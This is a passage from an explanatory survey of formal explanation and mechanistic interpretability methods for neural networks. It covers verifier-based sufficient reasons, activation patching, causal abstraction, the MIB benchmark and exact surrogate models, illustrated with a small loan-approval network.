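A verifier usually starts by computing ranges. For A with incomes up to 3.5, h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 is exactly 0.5, so the score lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and cannot reach 1. In larger networks the ranges are often too wide to show whether the decision can change. The verifier then picks a ReLU unit that might be on or off, checks the two cases separately, and repeats this with other units. With n undecided units there can be 2^n cases. The problem is NP-hard, and practical verifiers stop without an answer after a time limit.

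The basic algorithm needs one such query for each feature, so 784 for an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, uses fewer queries by testing pixels in batches. Finding a smallest sufficient reason takes exponentially many queries in the worst case. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods could compute provably minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU units.

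Running the queries on a smaller network reduces the computation they need. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge units that behave similarly and have the reduced network output a range that is certain to contain the original's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the reduced network is therefore sufficient for the original. If a set is not sufficient for the reduced network, the program tests the counterexample on the original. If the counterexample holds there too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise, the reduction was too coarse, so the program restores some of the merged units and repeats the query. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% at each step.

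The reduction cut the average time to explain an MNIST image from 208 to 122 seconds, and a traffic sign from about six and a half hours to under three. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, explanations averaged 204 pixels with the reduction and 409 without it.

The experiments allowed a very narrow range of changes. Free pixels in the MNIST images could move by only 0.01, on what is normally a scale from 0 to 1. The proof therefore shows that if those 204 pixels stay fixed, changes that small to the other 580 cannot alter the answer. Bassan and colleagues also tested two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which choose features by sampling instead of proof. Even for such small changes, at most 25% of these methods' explanations were sufficient on any of the three image collections.

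### When the verifier cannot decide

FaVeX, an algorithm by De Palma and colleagues, makes better use of the similarity between successive queries, which differ by only about one feature. It tests pixels in batches until a single pixel fails, then tests them one by one. To look for a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the output in the previous query and varies only the new pixel. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLU units, it took 26 seconds on average, compared with 518 for the one-by-one method.

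This isn't enough for large networks, where most queries run out of time. The usual response is to keep any undecided pixel fixed, so the explanation is sufficient but may contain many unnecessary pixels. On networks with tens of thousands of units or more, this approach took 45 minutes to seven hours per image and found no counterexamples.

De Palma and colleagues therefore define an explanation relative to the verifier. It divides the features into those that the verifier proved could vary, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. Later queries let the undecided features vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The table gives their MNIST results, using the older definition for the two small networks and the new one for the two large networks.

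| ReLU units | Free pixels may move by | Pixels in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| up to 25,000 | 0.25 | 255, of which 94 undecided | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457, of which 249 undecided | 74 minutes |

The last row averages only three images, and both large networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that even these networks are small compared with many used in practice.

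They regard the features with counterexamples as the more important part of the explanation. Their small example, a tumour classifier with nine inputs, gives some reason for caution. Under the older definition, the verifier proved that the eighth input could vary freely. Under the new one, it has a counterexample, because the seventh input, which the verifier could not decide, can now vary as well. The counterexample is real, but it doesn't show that the eighth input is needed when the seventh stays fixed.

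### Models that are easier to explain

Another option is to choose a model for which the proofs are easy. A neural additive model uses a small network to compute a separate score from each feature, then adds up the scores. A verifier can then find how far each feature could push the total towards the opposite decision. Suppose the total is 5 points from the threshold and four features could push it towards the threshold by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6 points. The first two can vary together, because they push the total by at most 3 points. Letting the third vary as well would raise this to 7, so the third and fourth have to stay fixed. For this kind of model, letting features vary in order from the smallest possible push to the largest always gives a smallest sufficient reason.

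*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that this takes only a logarithmic number of verifier queries. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method's worst case as linear, which is still far better than exponential.

But such a model can't represent interactions between features, such as a debt that matters only at low incomes. Refaeli and colleagues prove that allowing even interactions among a small, fixed number of features makes finding a smallest sufficient reason as hard as it is for general networks. The problem becomes manageable again if features interact only within small groups. On nine data sets with models of this kind, their method found smaller explanations on average than two versions of the basic algorithm. On German credit records, it needed 31% of the features, compared with 66% and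 55%, and took under four minutes, compared with 51 and 27 minutes.

For models without such groups, they use a stricter condition that allows a free feature to take different values in different parts of the model. Any set that passes is still sufficient, but some sets fail only because of combinations of values that could never occur. This version was faster on eight of the nine data sets but gave the smallest average explanation on only four.

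### Almost sufficient

An explanation can also be a set of features that nearly always fixes the output. If A's debt stays at 2.5 and all incomes from 0 to 5 are equally likely, the network refuses 80% of the time. If A's income stays at 3 and all debts from 0 to 5 are equally likely, it refuses 60% of the time. Debt is therefore the better one-feature explanation, although neither feature is sufficient on its own.

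Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) look for the set of at most k features that minimises the relevance error, which is the probability that an input sharing those features gets a different output. They imagine an approved applicant whose strict sufficient reason has six conditions, including citizenship and account age. Two conditions, on income and debt-to-income ratio, might be enough for approval for all but 2% of the applicants who meet them.

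The probability depends on which applicants one expects, just as a strict guarantee depends on the range. If few people earn more than 4, A's debt explains far more than 80% of cases. An individual also can't tell whether they belong to the 2%. Giving up certainty doesn't make the computation easy either, since finding the best set for a neural network is believed to be even harder than NP-complete problems. Koriche and colleagues therefore optimise a more tractable measure that limits the relevance error.

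The task becomes easier when the explanation has to cover the whole model. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for a small set of features such that two random inputs that agree on them usually get the same output. Their algorithm only needs to run the model, and with high probability it finds a set close to the best one. Its running time still grows quickly with the number of features allowed in the explanation.

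### Causal explanations of images

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReX, a tool that also requires only running the model. ReX is based on the Halpern–Pearl account of actual causes. Its causal model has one variable for each pixel, which records whether the pixel is visible or masked, and one for whether the classifier still gives its original answer. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels for which the classifier gives its original answer when all other pixels are masked.

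*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves that causal and logical explanations are equivalent if the causal explanation has to hold for every possible value of the other pixels. Computing either kind exactly is intractable, so ReX uses an approximation. It ranks the pixels by their estimated responsibility for the classifier's answer and reveals them in that order until the classifier gives its original answer again. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, computing several kinds of explanation took about six seconds per image. Across three classifiers, ReX needed on average about 4% of the pixels to recover the answer, compared with 14% when LIME supplied the ranking.

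However, the equivalence theorem covers explanations that hold for all values of the other pixels, while the speed was measured in experiments that set masked pixels to zero. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50 to classify the image as a ladybug, but revealing a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to a newt. The small set was therefore not a sufficient reason in the logical sense. ReX provides evidence, but not proof, about classifiers that are too large for verifiers.

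### What a set of pixels tells a person

A common objection is that a provable set of pixels may mean little to anyone. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once, and these explanations contain hundreds. Counting pixels exaggerates the difficulty, since people see shapes rather than individual pixels, but highlighting 457 of the 784 pixels in a digit hardly singles out a shape. Very small sets can reproduce the model's answer with much less confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6 from the full image, but only 0.04 from the sufficient pixels alone.

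Kelly and Chockler reply that they do not claim their explanations are easier to interpret. They want to find out what the classifier uses, even if a person would not use it. For example, when they masked the key pixels in a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 classified the image as a guenon, another kind of monkey. They concluded that it used the muzzle to tell the two apart. De Palma and colleagues concede that a standard explanation can be too large to be meaningful, and instead point to the pixels that have counterexamples. In one of their images, these pixels suggest how the digit could turn into another. This is a reasonable use of counterexamples, but a few chosen pictures are weak evidence that readers generally understand them.

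The objection is weaker when the features already mean something, as income and debt do. The explanation can then also be more informative than a list of fixed values. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe explanations that give ranges or formulas. A's exact figures cover only A, whereas "debt of at least 2.5 and income of at most 3.5" guarantees a refusal for many applicants. The condition "debt above 2 and income below twice the debt, minus 1" covers still more, but A has to do some arithmetic to use it. Kolárik and colleagues note that more general explanations are often harder to read.

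Some methods for images treat clusters of neighbouring pixels as single features, and some networks have an intermediate layer of concepts that people have defined. A sufficient reason in terms of such concepts could be short and readable. But a proof that "striped" and "four-legged" fix the answer "zebra" would take the concept values as given, so someone would still have to check that the unit labelled "striped" responds to stripes.

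## Causal experiments on a network's internal parts

A proof that the units labelled "striped" and "four-legged" determine the answer "zebra" explains that answer only as far as those labels are accurate. An engineer can check a label, or find out what an unlabelled unit does, by changing the unit's value during a run and watching the output. Such experiments are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern form to work around 2020 that described networks as understandable features connected by understandable algorithms.

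### Why engineers can set any unit

Like any other network, the loan network is a structural causal model. Asiaee (2026) describes the general case in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The input is the only background variable and the only source of randomness, and fixed equations determine every hidden value and the output from it.

A network is much easier to experiment on than A's finances, because anyone who has its weights can rerun A's application with a different h2 as often as they like. The hard part is choosing the new value and interpreting the result.

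### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its value to zero, or to its average over many inputs. Forcing h2 to zero, which raised A's score to 0.5, was an ablation. Setting h1 to zero instead lowers the score to −0.5. But zero is an arbitrary choice, and if a unit is never near zero in ordinary use, setting it to zero shows how a damaged network behaves.

Activation patching usually takes the new value from a second input, the donor:

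1. Run the network on the donor and store its hidden values. A donor with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 has h1 = 3 and h2 = 0, so the score is 3 and the network approves the loan.
2. Run the network on the base input, here applicant A.
3. At the chosen unit, overwrite A's value with the donor's.
4. Let the network finish, and compare the output with A's original refusal.

A patch of this kind is also known as an interchange intervention.

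| Run for applicant A | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | refused |
| With the donor's h1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | approved |
| With the donor's h2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | refused |
| With both | 3 | 0 | 3 | approved |

Only the difference in h1 is enough by itself to reverse the refusal, but this result depends on the donor. Another donor, with A's income of 3 but a debt of 2, has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and just qualifies. Putting either value alone into A's run gives a score of 0.5 and another refusal, while putting in both gives 1 and approval. An engineer who patched one unit at a time from this donor would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

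*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines activation patching in language models, where the effects of two components may not add up. It proves that patching one site at a time misses whole classes of interaction. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction the theory predicted was more than ten times as visible when both sites were patched together.

Patching can also put a network into a state that no input produces. The run with the donor's h1 combines h1 = 3 with h2 = 0.5, and only an applicant with an income of 5.5 and a debt of 2.5 would produce both values. If no income exceeds 5, no such applicant exists. This causes no problem in the loan network, which just subtracts one value from the other.

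In a larger network, an unnatural combination of internal values might switch on units that play no part in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal values outside their natural range. They also built examples in which a patch gave exactly the predicted output, but through a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

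### Circuits

Researchers often want to know which few of a network's thousands of components produce a particular behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for the network's behaviour on some task.

Indirect object identification is a much-studied example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words.

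To test a circuit C, researchers patch everything outside it with values from a counterfactual input and see how much of the behaviour survives. One common measure is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures the behaviour, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. In the loan network, let m be the score, the donor the input and A the counterfactual. The full network scores 3, and the fully patched one scores 0. A circuit that contains only h1 keeps h1 = 3 and takes A's h2 of 0.5, so it scores 2.5 and f is 0.83. A circuit that contains only h2 gets 0.17.

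Patching connections one at a time takes at least one run per connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, though somewhat less accurately.

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but people still have to work out what its components do, usually by hand (Sun and Toneva, 2026, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*). The alternative is to guess the algorithm first and then test whether the network follows it.

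### Testing a guess about the algorithm

Suppose someone claims that a language model adds two-digit numbers as children do, by carrying a one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. Computing 17 + 25 with a carry of 0 gives 32 instead of 42. If the claim is right, and someone has found where the model stores the carry, then patching in the value from 30 + 47 while the model computes 17 + 25 should make it answer 32. Few other algorithms would produce this mistake, so observing it would be good evidence for the claim.

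Causal abstraction generalises this test. A simple model H is a causal abstraction of a network N if the states of N can be translated into states of H so that interventions on H match interventions on N. For a variable X of H that the network stores in a part Π, a base input b and a donor c, this requires

translation of [N run on b, with Π taken from c] = [H run on b, with X taken from c].

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable of H. Constructive abstraction, a stricter form, also divides the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of H and one for the rest.

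In practice researchers compare only final outputs, on a sample D of pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ over (b, c) in D of [H with X from c, run on b = N with Π from c, run on b],

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise.

This test is stricter than comparing a surrogate's ordinary outputs with the network's. Under the exact rule for the loan network, an applicant needs an income of debt + 1 if the debt is at most 2, and of 2 × debt − 1 otherwise. We can read the rule as a causal model that first computes a required income from the debt and then compares it with the actual income. The rule gets every decision right, but that doesn't show whether either hidden unit stores the required income.

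| Base | Required income taken from | Rule predicts | Network with h1 swapped | Network with h2 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 2.5) | donor: 3 | approval | approval | refusal |
| Donor (5, 2) | A: 4 | approval | refusal | approval |

On these two pairs, each unit has an IIA of 50%. Combining the units doesn't help either, because an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 has the same hidden values as the donor, 3 and 0, but a required income of 2 instead of 3. The hidden layer therefore doesn't preserve the required income. The rule is a perfect surrogate for the network's decisions, but it doesn't describe how the hidden layer reaches them.

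### Variables spread over several units

Networks often spread a variable over many units, so testing units one by one can miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such variables. DAS rotates the space of hidden values so that each new coordinate is a mixture of units, then replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the donor's. It rotates the result back, and the network finishes its computation. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the high-level model's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

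In the loan network, the score is the difference between the two units, h1 − h2, so neither unit stores it alone. A suitable rotation has the coordinates (h1 − h2)/√2 and (h1 + h2)/√2. Replacing the first coordinate in A's run with the donor's value gives A the donor's score of 3. But rotating back gives h1 = 2 and h2 = −1. A ReLU unit can't output a negative number, so DAS has found the right variable by putting the network into a state that no input could produce.

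Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two simple tasks, judging whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. But the entailment variable consisted of separate representations of the words' identities, so a perfect alignment does not mean that the variable is a basic unit of the computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several different algorithms can align with the same network, so a perfect alignment does not identify a unique explanation either. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates a variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

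### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to test new methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding causal variables. The tracks share four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The variable track also includes a task on finding where a model stores a city's country, continent and language. The benchmark uses the language models Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. It also includes a fifth model trained to contain a known circuit, so that results can be compared with a correct answer.

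In the circuit track, a refined form of attribution patching did best on average. Attribution patching only approximates exact patching of each connection, but it sometimes did better. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, the average gap between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's was 0.49 with exact patching and 0.02 with the approximation, where 0 is perfect. This may be partly because exact patching was so slow that it had to use fewer examples. Exact patching also measures each connection on its own, so it can miss connections that matter only together.

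The variable track compared DAS with several ways of choosing what to swap, including selecting individual neurons and selecting features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that rewrites hidden values as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers had hoped these features would correspond to natural concepts. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers.

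| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole hidden vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| A city's continent | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| A city's language | 63% | 58% | 55% | 47% |
| Carried one in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

SAE features did no better than plain neurons overall, even though they require an extra network to produce. The comparison tests fairly directly whether SAE features help find variables that researchers already have in mind, but not whether they help discover variables that nobody has thought of. DAS's lead is unsurprising because it learned its coordinates from the high-level model.

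Swapping the whole hidden vector at the best layer scored up to 100% for the variable "the answer itself", but this swap carries over everything about the donor, so the score cannot show that the model stores the answer separately from anything else. To address this, the benchmark also includes variables such as the answer's position, for which the predicted output differs from the donor's answer.

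The clearest failure was on the carried one, where results were at chance for Gemma-2 and only slightly encouraging for Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not carry a one at all, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. The second possibility is a reason to try more flexible maps.

### Non-linear maps and random networks

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition, used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams improved on the circuit results by combining several methods, or by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples.

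Only one team entered the variable track. It added non-linear steps to DAS and raised accuracy for Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% on continents, from 58% to 70% on countries and from 63% to 72% on languages. The simpler of its two methods did about as well as the more flexible one. On the carry-the-one variable, the team entered only the simpler method, which scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS.

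Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give strong reasons to doubt that a better score from a more flexible map means a better explanation. They trained non-linear maps on networks with random weights. On a task of comparing two equalities, the maps reached an IIA of over 80% with an algorithm the network had never learned. On indirect object identification, they reached 100% for untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

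Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task. A swap combines some coordinates from the base with others from the donor, and usually no real input produces the resulting point. An unrestricted map can convert that point into any hidden state, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, and the experiment provides no evidence about the network.

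The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and that every possible output can be reached from some hidden state in each layer. The loan network violates the first assumption. The donor and the applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 have the same hidden-layer values, so even an unrestricted map could not find the required income there. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the networks behind language models, almost certainly satisfy the first assumption when their weights are random real numbers.

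Restricting the map to rotations avoids the problem, because a rotation can't carry out much of an algorithm by itself. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. However, evidence suggests that networks store some variables non-linearly, and a linear search would miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and offer no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

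Testing on new inputs exposes some of the empty alignments. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, the IIA was low. Another control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. The shared-task results are less suspect than the word "non-linear" suggests, because the more flexible method used its extra network only during training. Arad and colleagues still want further checks that the variables this method found belong to the model.

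### Inputs on which an interpretation holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that an interpretation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and useless for the rest. To distinguish these cases, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, build a graph with one node for each input and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the outputs the interpretation predicts. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to recognise new members of the group.

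Suppose, for example, someone claims that the loan network approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt by at least 1, and that h1 stores the difference. For applicants with debts of at most 2, h2 is always zero and every swap of h1 has the predicted result. The claim starts to fail for debts above 2, and this split between applicants points to h2 as the variable missing from the claim.

Li and colleagues used the method this way on a version of GPT-2 they had trained to evaluate the formula "(P and Q) or R". At one point in the network, a variable for the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. It worked mostly on inputs where "P and Q" was false, so the answer was just R. This suggested adding "P and Q" as a separate variable, and repeating the process recovered the whole formula. The swaps also ruled out the logically equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which comparing ordinary outputs could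 not have done.

In a second experiment, Gemma-2 read ten short statements about, for example, who filled a cup with what, and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the statement by its position. Only 24% of the pairs were connected. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last, but failed for those in between. A classifier that used SAE features picked out new inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 98%, compared with 90% for a classifier that used position alone. SAE features may therefore be useful for finding the inputs on which an explanation holds, even if they are poor places to swap variables.

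In a third, less convincing experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1 that stores a city's language. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, though it was about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a part of the network with no connection to language could pass the same test. Li and colleagues conclude that the method had not captured language in general.

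### Certificates for a stated distribution

Even a well-chosen test usually covers only a few thousand swaps, and researchers often watch the results and stop when they look good. Asiaee's certified interventional fidelity measures the resulting uncertainty. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how likely each is. The score is an average over that population, so it can be given a confidence interval. With a sample size fixed in advance, 738 swaps are enough to estimate an IIA to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid if the researcher checks them after every run, and a way to test likely failures more often without biasing the result.

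One experiment used a digit classifier with 512 units in its second hidden layer and simplified versions that kept only some of them. The best simplified version kept 256 units. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, this version's estimated fidelity under intervention was 99%, and 64 runs were enough to certify fidelity of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, the estimate fell to 69%. Because the estimate depends on the swap rate, it is incomplete without that rate.

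On GPT-2 Small, circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered 96–97% of the model's behaviour on indirect object identification. About 110 runs certified that the three-head circuit recovered at least 90% of it. Asiaee notes that such a certificate concerns only the estimate and does not show that the circuit, or the high-level model, is the right description of the mechanism.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

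*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) addresses the gap that certificates leave. A patch shows that the output changed. Concluding that the patched components are the mechanism also requires assuming that they include every relevant pathway, that the patch did not activate a dormant one, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. DAS requires assuming that the search found a real alignment instead of creating one. Sutter and colleagues challenge this assumption.

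Lin and Liu want papers to state whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if it failed. They examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. They also report none among 30 papers in a larger audit, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed such sections. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because readers need to know any assumption a result relies on.

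### From one run to every applicant

The network's output after a specific intervention is the most certain result of the experiment, and also the narrowest. With the donor's h1, the network gives A a score of 2.5, and anyone with the weights can confirm this in one run. A has no access to the weights and has to trust the bank about this result, but could test a counterfactual about income or debt by submitting another application.

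Suppose an engineer now puts the donor's h1 into the runs of a thousand other applicants, all with debts below 4, and the network approves every one. The same value of h1 can still lead to a refusal when the debt is larger. With h1 fixed at 3, the score is 3 − h2, which is at least 1 only if the debt is at most 4, so an applicant who owes 4.5 gets a score of 0.5 and is refused. A statistical certificate from the thousand runs would be correct for applicants like those in the sample, but it would not cover this one. Covering every applicant in a range requires a proof, either from the formulas or from a neural network verifier that treats the patched network as a separate network.

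## Decision trees, diagrams and automata that stand in for a model

Claims about every applicant are easier to prove when the model has a form that is simple to reason about. One way to get such a form is to build a second model that gives the same answers as the first. People can then read the second model, run it or prove things about it.

In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) proposed using small programs to explain models. They also introduced LIME, whose explanations are usually linear formulas. They argued that no single format suits every model and reader, but that a programming language can express linear formulas, decision trees, lists of rules and mixtures of all three. Many people can read code, and software analysis tools could examine the explanation further.

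Like LIME, their method runs the model f on many variations Z of an input x. It then looks for the program p that solves

min over p:  L(f, p, Z, Πx) + Ω(p).

L measures how badly the program's outputs match the model's, and the weights Πx give more importance to variations close to x. Ω penalizes complexity. In the prototype, it is zero for programs with fewer than eight nodes (each operator, feature and constant counts as one) and infinite for longer programs. The search repeatedly adds, removes or replaces a random part of the program, and over time becomes less likely to accept changes that make the program worse.

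For applicant A, a suitable program would be "approve if income ≥ 2 × debt − 1", which has seven nodes. It matches the loan network for every debt above 2, but it would approve someone with an income of 1 and a debt of 1, whom the network refuses. A program that matches the network for every applicant needs 13 nodes, so the prototype would never return it.

Singh and colleagues also explained some decision trees this way, because readers could compare the resulting program with the tree. For one hospital patient, the program was almost right, but it assumed the patient was alive, an assumption the tree did not make. The paper shows a few examples from two data sets and leaves tests with users to future work.

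These programs, like LIME's formulas, are approximate surrogates. An exact surrogate expresses the same function as the model in another form, so anything proved about its outputs also holds for the model's.

### Merging a random forest into one diagram

Random forests are good candidates for exact surrogates. Each tree is easy to follow, but a forest may have thousands of them, and its prediction depends on their vote. *Algebraic aggregation of random forests* (Gossen and Steffen, 2021) merges all the trees into one algebraic decision diagram. Like a decision tree, the diagram applies a series of yes-or-no tests, but the tests come in a fixed order and identical sub-branches are stored only once. It is called "algebraic" because its leaves hold values that a program can add together.

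Suppose that three trees vote on loans:

- Tree 1 approves if the debt is at most 2.
- Tree 2 approves if the income is at least 4.
- Tree 3 approves if the debt is at most 3.

The merge has three steps:

1. Add the trees. Each answer becomes a vote, (1, 0) for approval or (0, 1) for refusal. To add two trees, the program attaches a copy of the second to every leaf of the first and sums the votes along each path. With three trees there are eight paths, each ending in a count such as (2, 1).
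2. Replace each count with the winning answer, and merge branches that have become identical.
3. Remove impossible paths, such as those that require a debt of at most 2 and also above 3. The program goes down each path, collects the answers so far, and skips any question that they already settle.

The result approves applicants with debts up to 2, refuses those with debts above 3, and approves those in between if their income is at least 4. It gives the same decision as the three-tree vote for every applicant.

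The vote has to come after the last addition, because the winners in two halves of a forest don't determine the overall winner. Impossible paths can go earlier, after each addition, which keeps the intermediate diagrams small. Without this step, even 100 trees are difficult to merge, according to Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Forest GUMP*, which presents a web tool for the method. With it, Gossen and Steffen merged forests of 10,000 trees:

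| Data set | Nodes in forest | Nodes in diagram | Average steps per answer, forest | Average steps per answer, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses | 136,986 | 11 | 43,884 | 4 |
| Iris flowers | 135,952 | 1,267 | 44,044 | 7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,670,532 | 1,529 | 107,301 | 14 |
| Breast cancer | 5,494,682 | 3,760 | 130,361 | 18 |

These are small, standard data sets. The iris data, for example, describe 150 flowers by four measurements. In the worst case the diagram grows exponentially, and Gossen and Steffen expect forests with very many different questions to require approximation.

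### Reading the diagram

A diagram of 1,267 nodes is much smaller than the forest, but it is still too large to read comfortably. Even a 20-tree forest for the iris data, with 284 nodes in total, became a diagram of 310 nodes, which Murtovi and colleagues admit is "still frightening".

Explaining the answer for one flower, though, requires only that flower's path through the diagram. In their example, this path had nine tests. A smaller diagram, which only separates the flower's species from the other two, shortened it to five. One of the five was strict enough to make three others redundant, which left two conditions: a petal width of at least 0.75 and a petal length below 2.45. The forest assigns every flower that meets both conditions to the same species, so together they are a sufficient reason, stated as ranges.

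Murtovi and colleagues call this explanation minimal, but in their example they removed only tests that another test implied. A remaining test could still be unnecessary if the forest would give the same answer without it. Checking this would require the feature-by-feature method for finding sufficient reasons.

Forest GUMP can also prove properties of a forest. The user states an assumption, and the program removes every path in the forest's diagram that contradicts it. When Murtovi and colleagues assumed a petal length below 5.3 and a petal width below 1.67, no remaining leaf in the diagram of a three-tree forest gave the species virginica, which proves that the forest never classifies such flowers as virginica. The tool compares two forests by building a diagram of where they agree and disagree, and any path to "disagree" yields an example of an input they classify differently.

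The size of the diagram depends partly on chance. When Murtovi and colleagues changed only the random seed used in training, sizes ranged from 138 to 519 nodes, and the larger diagrams did not necessarily predict better. Someone who wants a readable model could therefore train several forests and keep one with a small diagram. Merging large forests still takes a lot of computation, but in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen report a way to build an equivalent tree more than ten times faster than earlier exact methods.

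### Splitting a ReLU network into regions

Each ReLU unit in a neural network acts like a test in a decision tree, because its output depends on whether its input is positive. Once we know the result of every test, the rest of the network is a linear formula. Schlüter and colleagues find these formulas by symbolic execution, a technique from software analysis that runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and follows both branches at every choice. The result is the typed affine decision structure described earlier, an exact tree-like form of the network.

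In the loan network, h1 splits applicants by whether x1 is at least x2, and h2 splits them by whether x2 is above 2. This gives four regions:

| Income x1 | Debt x2 | Score | The network approves if |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least x2 | at most 2 | x1 − x2 | x1 ≥ x2 + 1 |
| at least x2 | above 2 | x1 − 2·x2 + 2 | x1 ≥ 2·x2 − 1 |
| below x2 | at most 2 | 0 | never |
| below x2 | above 2 | 2 − x2 | never |

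All four reduce to a one-line version of the exact rule given earlier: approve if x1 is at least both x2 + 1 and 2·x2 − 1. For debts up to 2, the first condition is at least as strict as the second, and for larger debts the second is stricter. Anyone whose income is below their debt fails the first condition, so the last two regions need no separate rule.

The rule makes it easy to prove that more debt never turns a refusal into an approval. An applicant the network refuses fails at least one of the two conditions. Raising the debt raises the income both conditions require, so the applicant still fails that condition. The proof covers every possible applicant, and a reader can check it without a computer.

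Schlüter and colleagues can also subtract one network's structure from another's. If the difference is zero everywhere, the networks are equivalent. Otherwise, it shows where they differ and by how much. A bank could use this to find every applicant who would get a different decision after retraining. The same calculation can prove that two networks never differ by more than a chosen amount ε.

### Why the number of regions explodes

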